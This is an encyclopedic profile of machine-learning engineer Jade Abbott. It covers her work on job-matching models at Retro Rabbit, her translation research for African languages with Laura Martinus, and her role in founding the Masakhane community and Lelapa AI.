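# Jade Abbott: machine-learning engineer and co-founder of Masakhane and Lelapa AI

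## Education and engineering work at Retro Rabbit

Jade Abbott is a South African machine-learning engineer who works on software for African languages. She co-founded Masakhane, a volunteer research community, and Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company where she is chief technology officer. Before that, she spent several years at a software consultancy, putting language models into commercial use when few developers had tried to do so. Two problems from those years, scarce data and models that fail particular users, recur in her later work.

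Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to work with human language in tasks such as translation, transcription and search. Most NLP systems now learn from examples, so they do best in languages with a great deal of digital text. A low-resourced language has little digital text, recorded speech or software for building language tools. IsiZulu is low-resourced even though it has more than ten million native speakers. Developers who are short of data often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task or language. But in *How to Build Effective LLMs*, an InfoQ podcast on large language models, Abbott warned that a model trained in English often does poorly after fine-tuning on a language very different from anything in its original data.

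### Computer science and swarm robotics

Abbott's mother had been a developer, and her father liked science fiction. In TechCabal's *Lelapa AI's Jade Abbott is building AI that speaks African languages*, she recalls that her father built her first computer from salvaged parts. She said in *Working AI*, an interview published around 2020 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, that Isaac Asimov's books and the android Data in *Star Trek* made her want to build a robot friend she could talk to. She earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the University of Pretoria, and chose robotics.

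Abbott's master's degree was in swarm robotics, the study of how groups of simple robots can do a job together without a central controller. Each robot follows a few rules for responding to what it senses nearby, and designers often borrow those rules from social insects. A standard test is foraging, in which the robots search an area, pick up objects and carry them to a collection point. It is useful because it combines exploration, navigation, recognition and transport.

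In 2014 Abbott published a paper on prioritised foraging with Andries Engelbrecht, a computer scientist who supervised many master's students at Pretoria and later at Stellenbosch University. In this version of the task, some objects matter more than others, and the robots have to collect many objects while bringing in the important ones first. These aims conflict because a robot that takes whatever is nearest wastes trips on trivial items, but holding out for valuable ones means travelling further and using more energy.

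J. R. Lee, a later student of Engelbrecht's, worked on the same problem in 2023. According to the summary in Stellenbosch University's *Past Students*, Lee compared a baseline swarm with one modelled on desert ants and one modelled on honey bees, with the objects spread evenly, bunched around a centre or scattered in clusters. The honey-bee swarm was best at putting important items first but struggled to sustain a high rate of collection. The desert-ant swarm collected quickly but distinguished poorly between items. The baseline adapted fast but also prioritised badly. Lee's findings show that the choice of algorithm depends on how much speed one will give up to collect the right objects.

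Abbott describes her move to language as a discovery about what she had wanted all along. She told *Working AI* that she was interested in communication, not the robot. She gave TechCabal a more personal reason, that she grew up unable to speak "our own languages". Both accounts date from after the change, which seems to have been more gradual. She took her first software job while still studying for her master's. According to a 2018 speaker biography from PyCon ZA, South Africa's Python conference, she had been building software since 2013 and had only "recently completed" the degree. By then she had been working on a client's language problem for about three years, so the robotics degree and the language work probably overlapped for some of that time.

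### Consultancy work

The client came through Retro Rabbit, a South African software consultancy. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Retro Rabbit's Jade Abbott* (2018), a sponsored profile, describes the company as founded in 2003, with 160 staff and offices in Johannesburg, Pretoria and the Cape. Abbott was then a senior software developer and machine-learning engineer. Her first job, in 2013, was very likely also at Retro Rabbit. Neither the PyCon biography nor the DeepLearning.AI interview names her employer that year, but in the interview she goes directly from describing that job to describing the language project.

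Retro Rabbit builds custom software, and machine learning was only one of its tools. Abbott worked on projects in several African countries, in fields ranging from banking to what PyCon ZA lists as "social upliftment". Around 2020, her projects included insurance and employee wellness. She told *Working AI* that many of the staff were interested in machine learning and ended up using it, but that just as often a client asked for it and the team found that a database was enough.

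The language project did need machine learning. According to the abstract of *ML's Hidden Tasks*, a talk Abbott gave at QCon San Francisco in 2019, the project had begun about four years earlier and she was the only person on it with a machine-learning background. She gathered the data, trained the model, deployed it, persuaded the client to trust it and then maintained it.

### The matching system for Kalido

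Kalido was a startup that matched people with job opportunities. One user typed what they were looking for, another typed what they could offer, and the software had to predict whether they were a good match. This is a problem of semantic relatedness, or how close two phrases are in meaning. For example, someone who wants a website should be matched with someone whose profile says "JavaScript developer", although the two descriptions share no words.

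The team began with a crude rule that matched two phrases if they shared a word. *Machine Learning's Surprises*, Abbott's slides for the 2019 talk, illustrates the rule's failures with a user who wants someone to look after a cat. The offers include pet sitting, cat breeding, software development and chef lessons. The rule wrongly selects cat breeding and misses pet sitting.

Abbott then brought in deep learning, which at the time meant building a network in stages. An embedding turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, so "website" and "JavaScript" could now be close together despite having no overlap in spelling. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processed the phrase one word at a time and kept a running summary. A further network turned the result into a yes or a no.

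There was very little data and very little published advice on running such models in a product, so Abbott had to improvise ways to make results robust and repeatable. Word2Vec, a widely used set of word embeddings, had known gender and race biases and covered only English. In the slides, Abbott advised turning every such concern, including misspellings and malicious input, into something the team could measure.

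Abbott was about to give up on an LSTM when Google researchers released the language model BERT in October 2018. BERT uses the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design on which most modern language models are built, and comes already trained on a large body of text. She could therefore use Kalido's small dataset to fine-tune BERT to predict who should meet whom, without also having to train it to process English from scratch. Abbott told *Working AI* that the fine-tuned BERT beat the model she had worked on for a long time by 10 percent and went into production about three weeks later.

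The figure is Abbott's recollection, and she doesn't give the measure. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, a gain of ten percentage points would mean 85 percent, and a relative gain of a tenth would mean 82.5 percent. She also mentions only "a project" when she tells the BERT story, but it is fairly safe to connect it with Kalido. The slides show the same matching task first with an LSTM and then with a language model, and they close with the web addresses of Retro Rabbit and Kalido. The timing fits too. Abbott gave *Machine Learning in Real Life* (Abbott, 2018), a keynote on running a deep-learning model in production, on 12 October, the day after the BERT paper appeared. The system behind that keynote must have been the older one, and the switch came between then and the 2019 talk.

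### Bugs that are only partly fixed

A good average score didn't guarantee that the matching worked for the people using it. Abbott told InfoQ that a client once reported a "bug" in a language model. She expected an error message, but the client meant that the model failed on a certain kind of case. As an engineer she recognised that as a bug, but as a data scientist she knew that she couldn't judge a model on one example. She loosely dated the episode to 15 years before the podcast, which would put it before her first software job. The 2019 abstract, which gives a start of about 2015, is more reliable.

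She treated the complaint as one example of a wider fault. She looked for the pattern behind it, wrote a small set of test cases for that pattern, and filed the set in a tracking tool as the bug. Every model considered for release then had to run against all the filed sets. Unlike an ordinary software bug, which is either open or closed, each of these bugs had a percentage solved, which could rise with one model and fall with the next.

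The example on Abbott's slides began when the system matched a user who wanted to meet a doctor with someone offering marijuana and other drugs to improve health. She built seven test pairs around this match, and the model got three right. It correctly rejected a plain offer of marijuana for the person seeking a doctor, but it wrongly accepted an offer of drugs for cancer patients and wrongly rejected a general practitioner. The last failure is the most useful of the seven results because the complaint was about a bad match, while the test revealed a good match that the system was missing. Some of the expected answers are debatable, such as counting someone offering medicine as a proper match for a user who wants an addiction sponsor.

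The method can change a decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the general test set has 2,000 pairs, only ten of them about doctors, and the team has written a separate set of 40 pairs for the doctor bug.

| Model (all figures invented) | General test set, 2,000 pairs | Doctor bug, 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In service now | 1,600 right (80%) | 16 right (40%) |
| Candidate A | 1,640 right (82%) | 12 right (30%) |
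| Candidate B | 1,620 right (81%) | 34 right (85%) |

The team would release Candidate A if it looked only at the general score. Users who want a doctor would then get worse matches than before, and nobody would notice from the total, because failing all ten doctor pairs lowers it by only half a percentage point. If the team also looks at the second column, it can decide whether one point of overall accuracy is worth more than a working search for doctors. The client can help make that decision. Abbott's complaint about the ordinary test set was that it gave the business little information and little assurance.

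The small sets also make the scores less reliable. With 40 pairs, chance alone could shift Candidate B's score by about ten points in either direction, and with seven pairs a percentage means very little. A team can also raise the score without fixing the fault if the test cases, or near copies of them, get into the training data. Abbott's checks on new data included a search for duplicates and for this kind of leakage.

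Complaints soon outnumber the hours to deal with them, so she ranked them with a formula:

priority = share of users affected × normalised error × harm

In another invented case, a fault that affects 2 percent of users, with an error of 0.6 and a harm weight of 5, scores 0.06. A fault that affects 10 percent, with an error of 0.3 and a harm weight of 1, scores 0.03. The rarer fault goes first because of its harm weight, which someone has to choose. The top problem on Abbott's own list was a tendency to match too broadly in the arts, which scored 2.93, compared with 1.54 for a health-related problem. Once the team had picked a problem, it could collect more data for it, change the model or give the model new features, then retrain and score the candidates again.

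The tests kept changing as users' behaviour changed and new cases came in, which made old scores misleading. In one comparison on the slides, an earlier model scores 0.80 and its successor 0.75, but on the updated test set the earlier model scores only 0.72, lower than its successor. Abbott's rule was to re-evaluate every model whenever the test set changed. She also recorded which version of the data and code had produced each model, so that when a demonstration went wrong the team could find out what had changed since the day before.

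New training examples came from crowdsourced workers, who were rarely experts. Abbott reviewed a sample from each worker before accepting the batch, and sent conflicting labels to someone who knew the subject. The new data then went through automatic tests, much as new code does, before it joined the main dataset.

All of this evidence comes from Abbott, and she gives no before-and-after figures for the bug tracker, so how much it improved Kalido's matches is unknown. She told InfoQ that she regretted not turning the tools into a startup and would probably release a version as open source. While still at Retro Rabbit, she was researching machine translation for African languages in her free time, according to the speaker's note for *Machine Learning Plumbing*, a talk she gave at one of the company's events for students and developers.

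## The translation papers with Laura Martinus

Abbott's free-time research on translation led to *Towards Neural Machine Translation for African Languages*, a November 2018 paper written with Laura Martinus, who then worked on language technology at the CSIR, South Africa's national research council. In the paper, Abbott and Martinus (2018) thanked the organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual pan-African machine-learning gathering that began in 2017. Without it, they wrote, they would never have met or had the resources and confidence for the research. Abbott's job at Retro Rabbit also helped. She told *Working AI* that her work required her to keep up with research, which forced her to read papers and go to conferences.

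Abbott and Martinus must have met through the 2017 or 2018 Indaba, but it isn't clear which. According to a profile of Abbott in Innovators Under 35, an MIT Technology Review list, she presented a paper on translating African languages at the Indaba in 2017. That can hardly have been their joint paper, which cites research from August 2018. The University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* counts the 2019 Indaba as the third, so the 2017 one was the first, and they are unlikely to have brought joint work to the event where they met. Either Abbott presented earlier work of her own in 2017, or the profile has the wrong year. Their experiments were quick enough that they could have met as late as the 2018 Indaba.

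They justified the research on educational grounds. More than half of the content on the web was in English, and less than 0.1 percent was in South Africa's ten other official languages. Only 9.8 percent of South Africans spoke English as their main language in the 2011 census, so most young people would need translations to make full use of online lessons. Abbott later told *Working AI* that education was probably her favourite use for AI, because studies show that children learn mathematics better in the language they speak at home.

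### How the systems and the score work

A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Abbott and Martinus used Autshumato, a free set of parallel corpora made from South African government text. They began with English and Setswana, an official language of both South Africa and Botswana.

Earlier researchers had mostly used phrase-based systems, which count how often short phrases in two languages correspond and build a translation from the most likely matches. Abbott and Martinus instead trained two kinds of neural network, a Transformer and a convolutional model, which processes small windows of neighbouring words and combines them over several layers.

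A Transformer has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produces the translation one piece at a time. Both use attention, which calculates how much weight each position in a sentence should give every other position, so words that are far apart can affect each other directly. This is useful for Afrikaans, where "cannot" becomes "kan nie ... nie", with the second "nie" at the end of the sentence. *A Focus on Neural Machine Translation for African Languages* (Martinus and Abbott, 2019) uses this example to illustrate its trained model's attention weights.

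The usual score for such systems is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference. The calculation takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference (*p*₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, when it lowers the score. Suppose the reference is "the council must provide clean water to all residents", and the outputs of two systems each differ from it by one word.

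| Matches with the reference | "supply" in place of "provide" | "no" in place of "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Runs of two | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| BLEU | 59.7 | 75.1 |

The first output is a good translation, while the second is a mistranslation that would leave the town without water. The second scores higher only because its changed word is near the end, where it breaks fewer runs. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out many of these accidents, but BLEU still counts a correct synonym as a mistake.

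### English to Setswana in 2018

Abbott and Martinus divided the Setswana corpus into 111,300 sentences for training, 44,700 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They did little tuning, and each model trained in less than 12 hours on a single Nvidia K80, a graphics processor that was already several years old.

They compared their results with a phrase-based system from 2012, which had scored 28.8. Its developers had also used Autshumato, along with extra Setswana text and processing rules based on the language's grammar. The convolutional model scored slightly worse, at 27.77. The Transformer scored 33.12, or 33.53 if the scoring ignored capitalization.

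The paper's main claim is that the Transformer beat the older system by 5.33 points, but the scores show a gain of 4.73 without capitals or 4.32 with them. The discrepancy is probably due to a subtraction error. Abbott and Martinus put the convolutional model 1.02 points below the older system, which implies an unrounded baseline of 28.79. Subtracting that from 33.12 gives 4.33, exactly one point less than the published figure.

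Even the corrected gain is uncertain, because the developers of the 2012 system hadn't published their test sentences. Martinus and Abbott acknowledged in 2019 that scores from different test sets were "technically incomparable". They also left out a phrase-based system that scored 32.71, close to their own result, because its data wasn't public.

A Setswana speaker translated some of the output back into English, which gives a better idea of the quality. The Transformer translated a sentence about a project to create rural jobs almost intact, while the convolutional model produced a project to "create jobs that will create jobs". But the Transformer turned advice to take a shower instead of a bath into advice to "go really fast instead of baths".

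### Five languages in 2019

By the second paper, Martinus had moved to Explore, a data science company in Johannesburg, and Google provided the computing for the work. Martinus and Abbott wanted to address wider problems in the field as well as train more models. There was little data for African languages, and what existed was hard to find. Researchers often needed a connection to a particular university to get it, and many papers appeared only in small journals and conferences that Google Scholar didn't index. Few researchers shared their data or code, so others couldn't reproduce their results. The field attracted little funding or attention, which Martinus and Abbott linked to a belief that African languages would never become a main means of communication. There were no public benchmarks (fixed test sets with published scores) for comparing systems.

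Abbott and Martinus responded by putting their code, data and results on GitHub. Of the earlier studies they reviewed, only their own 2018 paper had released both data and code. Publishing everything in one place made the work easier to find, repeat and compare, although it couldn't fix the lack of text or funding.

This time they removed duplicate sentences from the Autshumato data before splitting it. They trained models from English into five languages and tested them on 3,000 sentences in each. In a short companion paper, *Benchmarking Neural Machine Translation for Southern African Languages*, Martinus and Abbott (2019) reported scores on a separate set of 500 sentences, which four professional translators had each translated independently. The two papers seem to use the same models, since their sample translations are identical.

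| Language | Sentence pairs after cleaning | Transformer BLEU, Autshumato test | Transformer BLEU, separate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 26,728 | 3.33 | 1.34 |
| Northern Sotho | 30,777 | 24.16 | 10.94 |
| Afrikaans | 53,172 | 35.26 | 20.60 |
| Setswana | 123,868 | 28.07 | 15.60 |
| Xitsonga | 193,587 | 49.74 | 17.98 |

The authors attributed the differences to the amount and quality of the data and to the structure of the words. All the languages except Afrikaans are agglutinative, meaning they build words by joining several meaningful parts. This gives a system many more word forms to learn, and would explain why Afrikaans did well with less than half as much data as Setswana.

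Northern Sotho scored seven times as high as isiZulu with only about 4,000 more pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. Word structure probably explains much of it. The isiZulu text has about three words for every four in the English, while the Northern Sotho text has about five for every four. An isiZulu word therefore tends to carry more information, and one wrong prefix makes the whole word count as wrong.

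The isiZulu data was also poor. One entry paired the English heading "Auctions" with a full sentence about consumer rights. Such errors affected testing as well as training, since even a perfect translation scores badly against the wrong reference. But isiZulu scored even lower on the professionally translated set, so bad test references can't be the main reason for its low score.

The researchers improved their results somewhat by changing how they split words. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Developers usually chose 30,000 to 40,000 pieces. For isiZulu and Northern Sotho, 4,000 worked better, presumably because each piece appears more often in a small dataset when there are fewer of them. The convolutional model's score for Northern Sotho rose from 7.41 with whole words to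 12.18.

### Had duplicates inflated the first score?

Setswana's best score fell by about five points between the two papers, from 33.12 or 33.53 to 28.07. Duplicates are an obvious possible cause, because they can put test sentences into the training data, the kind of leakage Abbott looked for in her work on Kalido. Martinus and Abbott confirmed that they hadn't cleaned the 2018 data.

The first dataset had 159,000 pairs and the cleaned one 123,868, so if both came from the same version of the corpus, about 22 percent of the pairs were extra copies. If every repeated sentence occurred exactly twice and the split was random, about 930 of the 3,000 test sentences would have had a copy in the training data. If a few sentences accounted for most of the repeats, the figure would be closer to 660.

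Duplicates probably inflated the first score, but the published results can't confirm this or show by how much. The second model had 22 percent fewer training sentences, a different test set and different training settings, any of which could have lowered its score. Neither paper reports a direct check, which would compare the 2018 model's scores on test sentences with and without a copy in the training data.

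Removing exact duplicates may not have been enough either. On the separate evaluation set, the Setswana score dropped to 15.60 and the Xitsonga score fell by almost two-thirds. Some loss is expected when a model trained on government documents is tested on other writing. However, one sample Xitsonga translation matches its 28-word reference exactly, and so does a long one in Northern Sotho. A system is very unlikely to do that with sentences unlike those in its training data, so unless someone copied the wrong line into the tables, near-duplicates probably survived the cleaning. The lower scores are therefore the better guide to how the models would have done on new text.

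### Translation quality since then

Newer systems have far surpassed these scores. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health and the COVID-19 pandemic. Google Translate did best from English into isiZulu, with a BLEU score of 20.31. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 17.72. The test differs from the 2019 ones, but that alone can't explain such a large improvement over 1.34 and 3.33.

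A score in the twenties means that the gist is clear but the grammar has major errors, according to the rule of thumb that Bansal and colleagues used. Google's score for translating English into isiZulu had barely changed from 19.60 in 2023. From isiZulu into English, Google scored 49.81, which counts as high quality. An isiZulu speaker can therefore make herself understood to an English-speaking doctor much more easily than she can read the doctor's reply.

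BLEU may understate the quality of the isiZulu output because it gives no credit for a word that is nearly right. Google passed the researchers' threshold for usable translation on chrF++, which also counts matching runs of letters, so they classed Google's output as borderline.

In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) tested translation models on health and technology texts in English and five African languages, including isiZulu. NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, translated single sentences better than every other model they tested, including GPT-4o, and fine-tuning substantially improved the models they chose for it. The team used roughly 14,000 translated sentences per language, fewer than the 18,709 isiZulu training pairs that Martinus and Abbott had in 2019. But the newer data was cleaner, and NLLB had already been trained on many languages, whereas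 the 2019 models were trained from scratch.

In *Pula*, Brown and Marivate (2024) built language models that beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at translating between Setswana and English. Their training data included Autshumato. They found that Setswana text was still scattered across websites, archives and cloud storage, much as Martinus and Abbott had complained five years earlier, and gathered 33 sources into one public collection.

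Abbott has continued to work on translation. She co-authored *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), which covers scientific writing in six African languages, including isiZulu and Northern Sotho. Its main measure is a version of COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, so the scores aren't comparable with BLEU scores. A fine-tuned NLLB model, which is small and open, did about as well as the commercial GPT-5.4 when translating from English into these two languages. Into isiZulu, the NLLB model scored 66.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.2, and into Northern Sotho both scored 70.7.

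Producing the data was difficult even for professional translators. The team first planned to translate whole papers, but some translators reported that scientific text took up to ten times as long as ordinary text, so the team switched to abstracts and short plain-language summaries. Where a language had no word for a scientific idea, the translators had to create one.

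## Co-founding Masakhane

Abbott's work with Martinus grew into the volunteer community Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Journalists and conference organisers usually describe Abbott as a co-founder but disagree about the year Masakhane began.

### When it began

Sources disagree on when Masakhane was founded. QCon London's *Speaker* page for Abbott gives 2017, as does the biography published with her 2025 talk, *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice*. In the talk itself, Abbott said "2018 or so", and MIT Technology Review's *Jade Abbott* also gives 2018. *Masakhane*, a short 2020 paper that Abbott co-wrote with Orife, Kreutzer and others, dates the founding to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, only months before the paper.

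Little evidence supports 2017 as the founding year. Abbott may have presented early translation work at that year's Indaba, but no source describes a group. The name also came later. In *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the 2018 Indaba, Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi (2019) write that the organisers chose "Masakhane" as that year's theme and urged all attendees to form new partnerships and projects.

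The same report lists Abbott's meeting with Martinus among the results of the 2018 event, so 2018 is the more likely year. The two started a weekly reading group on NLP and then wrote their Setswana paper. The name, the partnership and the weekly meetings therefore all date from 2018.

The wider community formed in 2019. VentureBeat reported that November, in *The Masakhane project wants machine translation and AI to transform Africa*, that Abbott and Martinus had created the project "earlier this year" after discussions at the Indaba and at Sauti Yetu, a smaller NLP meeting. In Daily Maverick's *AI could make African languages more accessible with machine translation*, Herman Kamper, a speech researcher at Stellenbosch University, traced the project's start to a room at the 2019 Indaba in Kenya where speakers of many languages decided to build as many translation systems as they could.

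Orife and colleagues date a survey of 37 members to February 2019, six months before the Kenyan Indaba. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the community's next paper dates a survey of 37 members to February 2020. The best date for the community is therefore 2019, and 2018 is a reasonable date for the collaboration behind it.

Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map* and VentureBeat both name Martinus and Abbott as the founders. *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages* (Fourie-Basson, 2021) credits only Abbott. The other two accounts were written closer to the events and drew on interviews with both women, so Martinus should share the credit. Kathleen Siminyu, who helped run a Nairobi group for women in machine learning, joined in 2019, and by early 2020 Slator described her as a chief investigator. Vukosi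 Marivate, a University of Pretoria computer scientist and one of the Indaba's organisers, co-wrote both of the community's main 2020 papers.

### How a newcomer took part

Newcomers didn't need a degree or an expensive computer. They opened a free notebook, a web page that mixes instructions with code, on Google Colab, where they could use a graphics processor for a few hours at a time. They chose a language, then followed the notebook's instructions to prepare the data, train a translation model and calculate its BLEU score. They then published their code, data and score on GitHub, where others could repeat the work. Members helped each other on Slack and in weekly video calls, and shared notes for anyone who missed a call.

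The notebook used Joey NMT, a translation toolkit for beginners that Julia Kreutzer had built with two colleagues. Kreutzer was then a doctoral student in Germany and later worked at Google Research. In January 2020 she trained an English-to-Afrikaans model and put it on the group's Slack as a bot. Slator quotes a tweet by Abbott saying that Kreutzer chose Afrikaans because, as a German speaker, she could more or less tell whether it was working. She couldn't have checked Yoruba or Luo this way, so the project needed people who spoke the languages.

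Most of the text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages, about 100 of them African. Abbott and Martinus learned of it through the 2019 conference in Florence where they presented their five-language paper. Abbott told VentureBeat that the data for one language grew from about 20,000 sentence pairs to a million.

The organisers also guarded against the leakage that may have inflated the 2018 Setswana score. They picked English sentences that had translations in as many of the languages as possible, reserved them for testing and removed them from the training data for every language. Otherwise, a later model trained on both Igbo and Yoruba could have seen English sentences from the Igbo test in its Yoruba training data, giving it an unfair advantage. However, sentences translated into so many languages tend to be common ones, so the test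 may be easier than ordinary text.

Some contributions were small. Kamper spent three days on his, and told Daily Maverick that the result came from forty-odd people each doing a little. Nigerian members created new data by translating their own theses and religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist access public records that were hard to extract from its internal systems.

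### Authorship under the symbol ∀

Both 2020 papers list ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community. Orife and colleagues put the remaining names in random order "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order".

The longer paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020), lists the names after ∀ in reverse alphabetical order by first name, so their order doesn't show who did the most work. Wilhelmina Nekoto comes first, Vukosi Marivate second, and Jade Abbott a little past the middle. But databases tend to drop the symbol, as the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, does on its author page for Abbott. People then cite the paper under Nekoto's name, which gives one member the prominence that the symbol was meant to prevent.

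Press coverage has tended to favour Abbott. Fourie-Basson wrote that Abbott was running sessions in Namibia to collect phrases from Damara speakers, but Nekoto and colleagues attribute those sessions to an unnamed Namibian participant. Abbott is South African, so Fourie-Basson probably credited her with someone else's work. MIT Technology Review credits her with organising the volunteers behind more than 400 models and 20 datasets. There is good evidence that she helped to start and organise the community, but none showing her share of the research, so the models and datasets are best credited to Masakhane as a whole.

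### The participatory-research paper

Nekoto and colleagues argued that a language can be low-resourced for lack of people as well as text. They wrote that translation research needs content creators to write in the language, translators, curators to select and check the data, language technologists to build the models, and evaluators to judge the output. It also depends on stakeholders, the people the system affects, whose demand keeps the work going. English-to-French translation has all of these people, but for many African languages, a technologist elsewhere downloads text she can't read, and nobody who speaks the language checks it.

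They hypothesized that participatory research could help develop translation for such languages. Participants without research training would supply sentences and also help choose the questions, gather data and interpret results. The authors treated Masakhane itself as the experiment and judged it by the number and variety of its participants, languages and results.

Membership grew from 144 in February 2020 to more than 400 by the time the paper came out late that year. The number of people publishing models rose only from 25 to 33. Some of the others were evaluating translations or collecting text, but many were probably inactive. In February, Orife and colleagues had already set a goal of getting inactive members to contribute.

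The 33 contributors published 46 benchmarks, including some for translation from English into 39 African languages. Many of these languages had no previously published score. BLEU scores ranged from 49.57 for Tshivenda to 1.96 for an isiZulu model trained on Autshumato, which was no better than Martinus and Abbott's 2019 result.

Eleven members then corrected about 700 translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. The researchers measured the extent of the corrections by calculating BLEU between the original output and the corrected version. They chose sentences from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks to test how well models trained mostly on religious text translated other subjects.

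| Language | Training pairs | BLEU, JW300 test | BLEU after correction, COVID-19 survey | BLEU after correction, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | not tested |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | not tested |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | not tested | 60.47 |

The Dendi model looked passable on JW300, but its evaluator rewrote almost all of its output. The real drop is probably larger than the table shows, because a corrected translation starts from the system's own words and so should match the output better than an independent translation would. For the same reason, the higher scores for Yoruba and Swahili don't prove that those models worked better outside religious text.

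Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data but very different results on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attributed this to Igbo's many dialects. The training data mixed them, while the evaluator had to choose one. The evaluators may also have differed in strictness. Hausa was the only language with two evaluators for the same material, and their judgements agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56.

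According to the abstract, human evaluations were done for a third of "over 30" languages. The results cover nine, which is closer to a quarter of the 39 languages with models from English. Still, the authors believed these were the first human evaluations for many of the languages. The work needed speakers of those languages, whom a distant laboratory usually lacks.

The paper also reports that 86.5 percent of participants said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. This figure seems to come from the voluntary survey of February 2020, since 32 of its 37 respondents would be 86.5 percent. The 37 respondents were about a quarter of the membership at the time, and people who had benefited were probably more likely to reply.

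The study shows that volunteers, many of them new to research, could build and assess translation systems in dozens of languages. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that participation worked better than a conventional project. Masakhane also had free computing, beginner-friendly software and a huge new corpus, any of which could explain much of the output. A fairer test would give a conventional team the same data and budget and have speakers judge both sets of translations.

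### The loss of JW300

The JW300 corpus turned out to be a legal problem. Its creators, Agić and Vulić, had collected it from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, mainly from the magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. On their conference poster, they described the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", a loose reference to a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. The website's terms prohibited text and data mining.

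A legal case study, *Masakhane*, says that a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi identified the problem in a 2023 audit. Masakhane asked the owners for permission, was refused, and gave up the JW300 corpus. This stopped some translation projects, kept members from sharing models trained on the text, and undermined the 2020 benchmarks, most of which relied on the corpus. Anyone can still read the code, but *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) confirms that the corpus is no longer public, so newcomers can't properly repeat the training.

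The law varied between members' countries. European Union rules let research organisations mine text they can lawfully access, even if a website's terms forbid it, and American researchers might have relied on fair use. Most African countries had no clear equivalent, so people there had the weakest legal protection, even though they had the fewest other sources of text.

The turn to community-made data began before the ban, although the case study presents it as a response. In 2021, Abbott and other members released a dataset in ten African languages for training software to find names of people, places and organisations. In 2022, they released translated news in 16 languages. According to the paper's abstract on *Jade Abbott*, the most effective way to add a language or subject was to fine-tune a large existing model on a small number of good translations. That made a corpus the size of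 JW300 less essential. Abbott later co-wrote the Esethu licence, which sets terms for sharing such data.

### Who sets the goals

Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, called Masakhane's success "unparalleled" and noted that its technologists also used the languages themselves. But they thought researchers should talk to language communities before setting goals. People with little experience of language software may not know what to ask for, or may see no reason to join. They suggested interviews and choice experiments, in which speakers compare possible tools with different features and prices. One person might prefer a cheap voice search in English to an expensive spell checker in her own language. They also recommended offline methods, since taking part in Masakhane required a steady internet connection.

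The community's papers partly address the criticism, although the main one predates it. Nekoto and colleagues wrote that members voted on meeting agendas and that contributors chose which languages to work on. Someone who joined because she wanted school material in her language could learn to train models and then influence what the group built. On its website, Masakhane also invites members to share their priorities and rejects "parachute research", in which outsiders use African data or labour without clear benefit to Africans.

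This gives members a say, but it doesn't reach people who never join. The group can't learn from a Slack vote what a farmer without internet access would want, and undergraduates made up the majority in the 2020 survey. Abbott herself supported the critics' point about access when she said in her 2025 talk that 43 percent of the continent lacked consistent electricity.

### The foundation and AfriScience-MT

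Masakhane now has a formal organisation, the Masakhane Research Foundation, alongside its volunteer community, which reports more than 1,000 participants. Masakhane's funders have included Google, the German development agency GIZ and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, according to Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*, the community's 2023 entry for an arts prize. The foundation hosts the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a five-year programme to build datasets and tools in more than 50 languages. Siminyu chairs the foundation's board, and Chenai Chair, formerly of Mozilla, leads the Hub.

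The Hub's website doesn't list Abbott among its staff. She still describes herself as a Masakhane co-founder, but her main job is at Lelapa AI, which she says she helped start partly because raising grants for Masakhane was so painful. Her clearest recent link to the community's research is AfriScience-MT, the 2026 scientific translation corpus. She co-wrote the corpus's paper, with Lelapa AI as her affiliation, with Marivate and researchers from Masakhane and several universities.

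For the corpus, Abdulmumin and colleagues chose 230 open-access papers in 11 fields, prioritizing those with African first authors. Science communicators wrote a plain summary of each paper and listed its technical terms. Professional translators then put the material into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu. The corpus contains 7,605 English sentences with translations into all six languages, and glossaries ranging from 130 terms in Hausa to 587 in Yoruba. The team kept each paper's sentences together when dividing the data, so no paper could appear in both training and testing.

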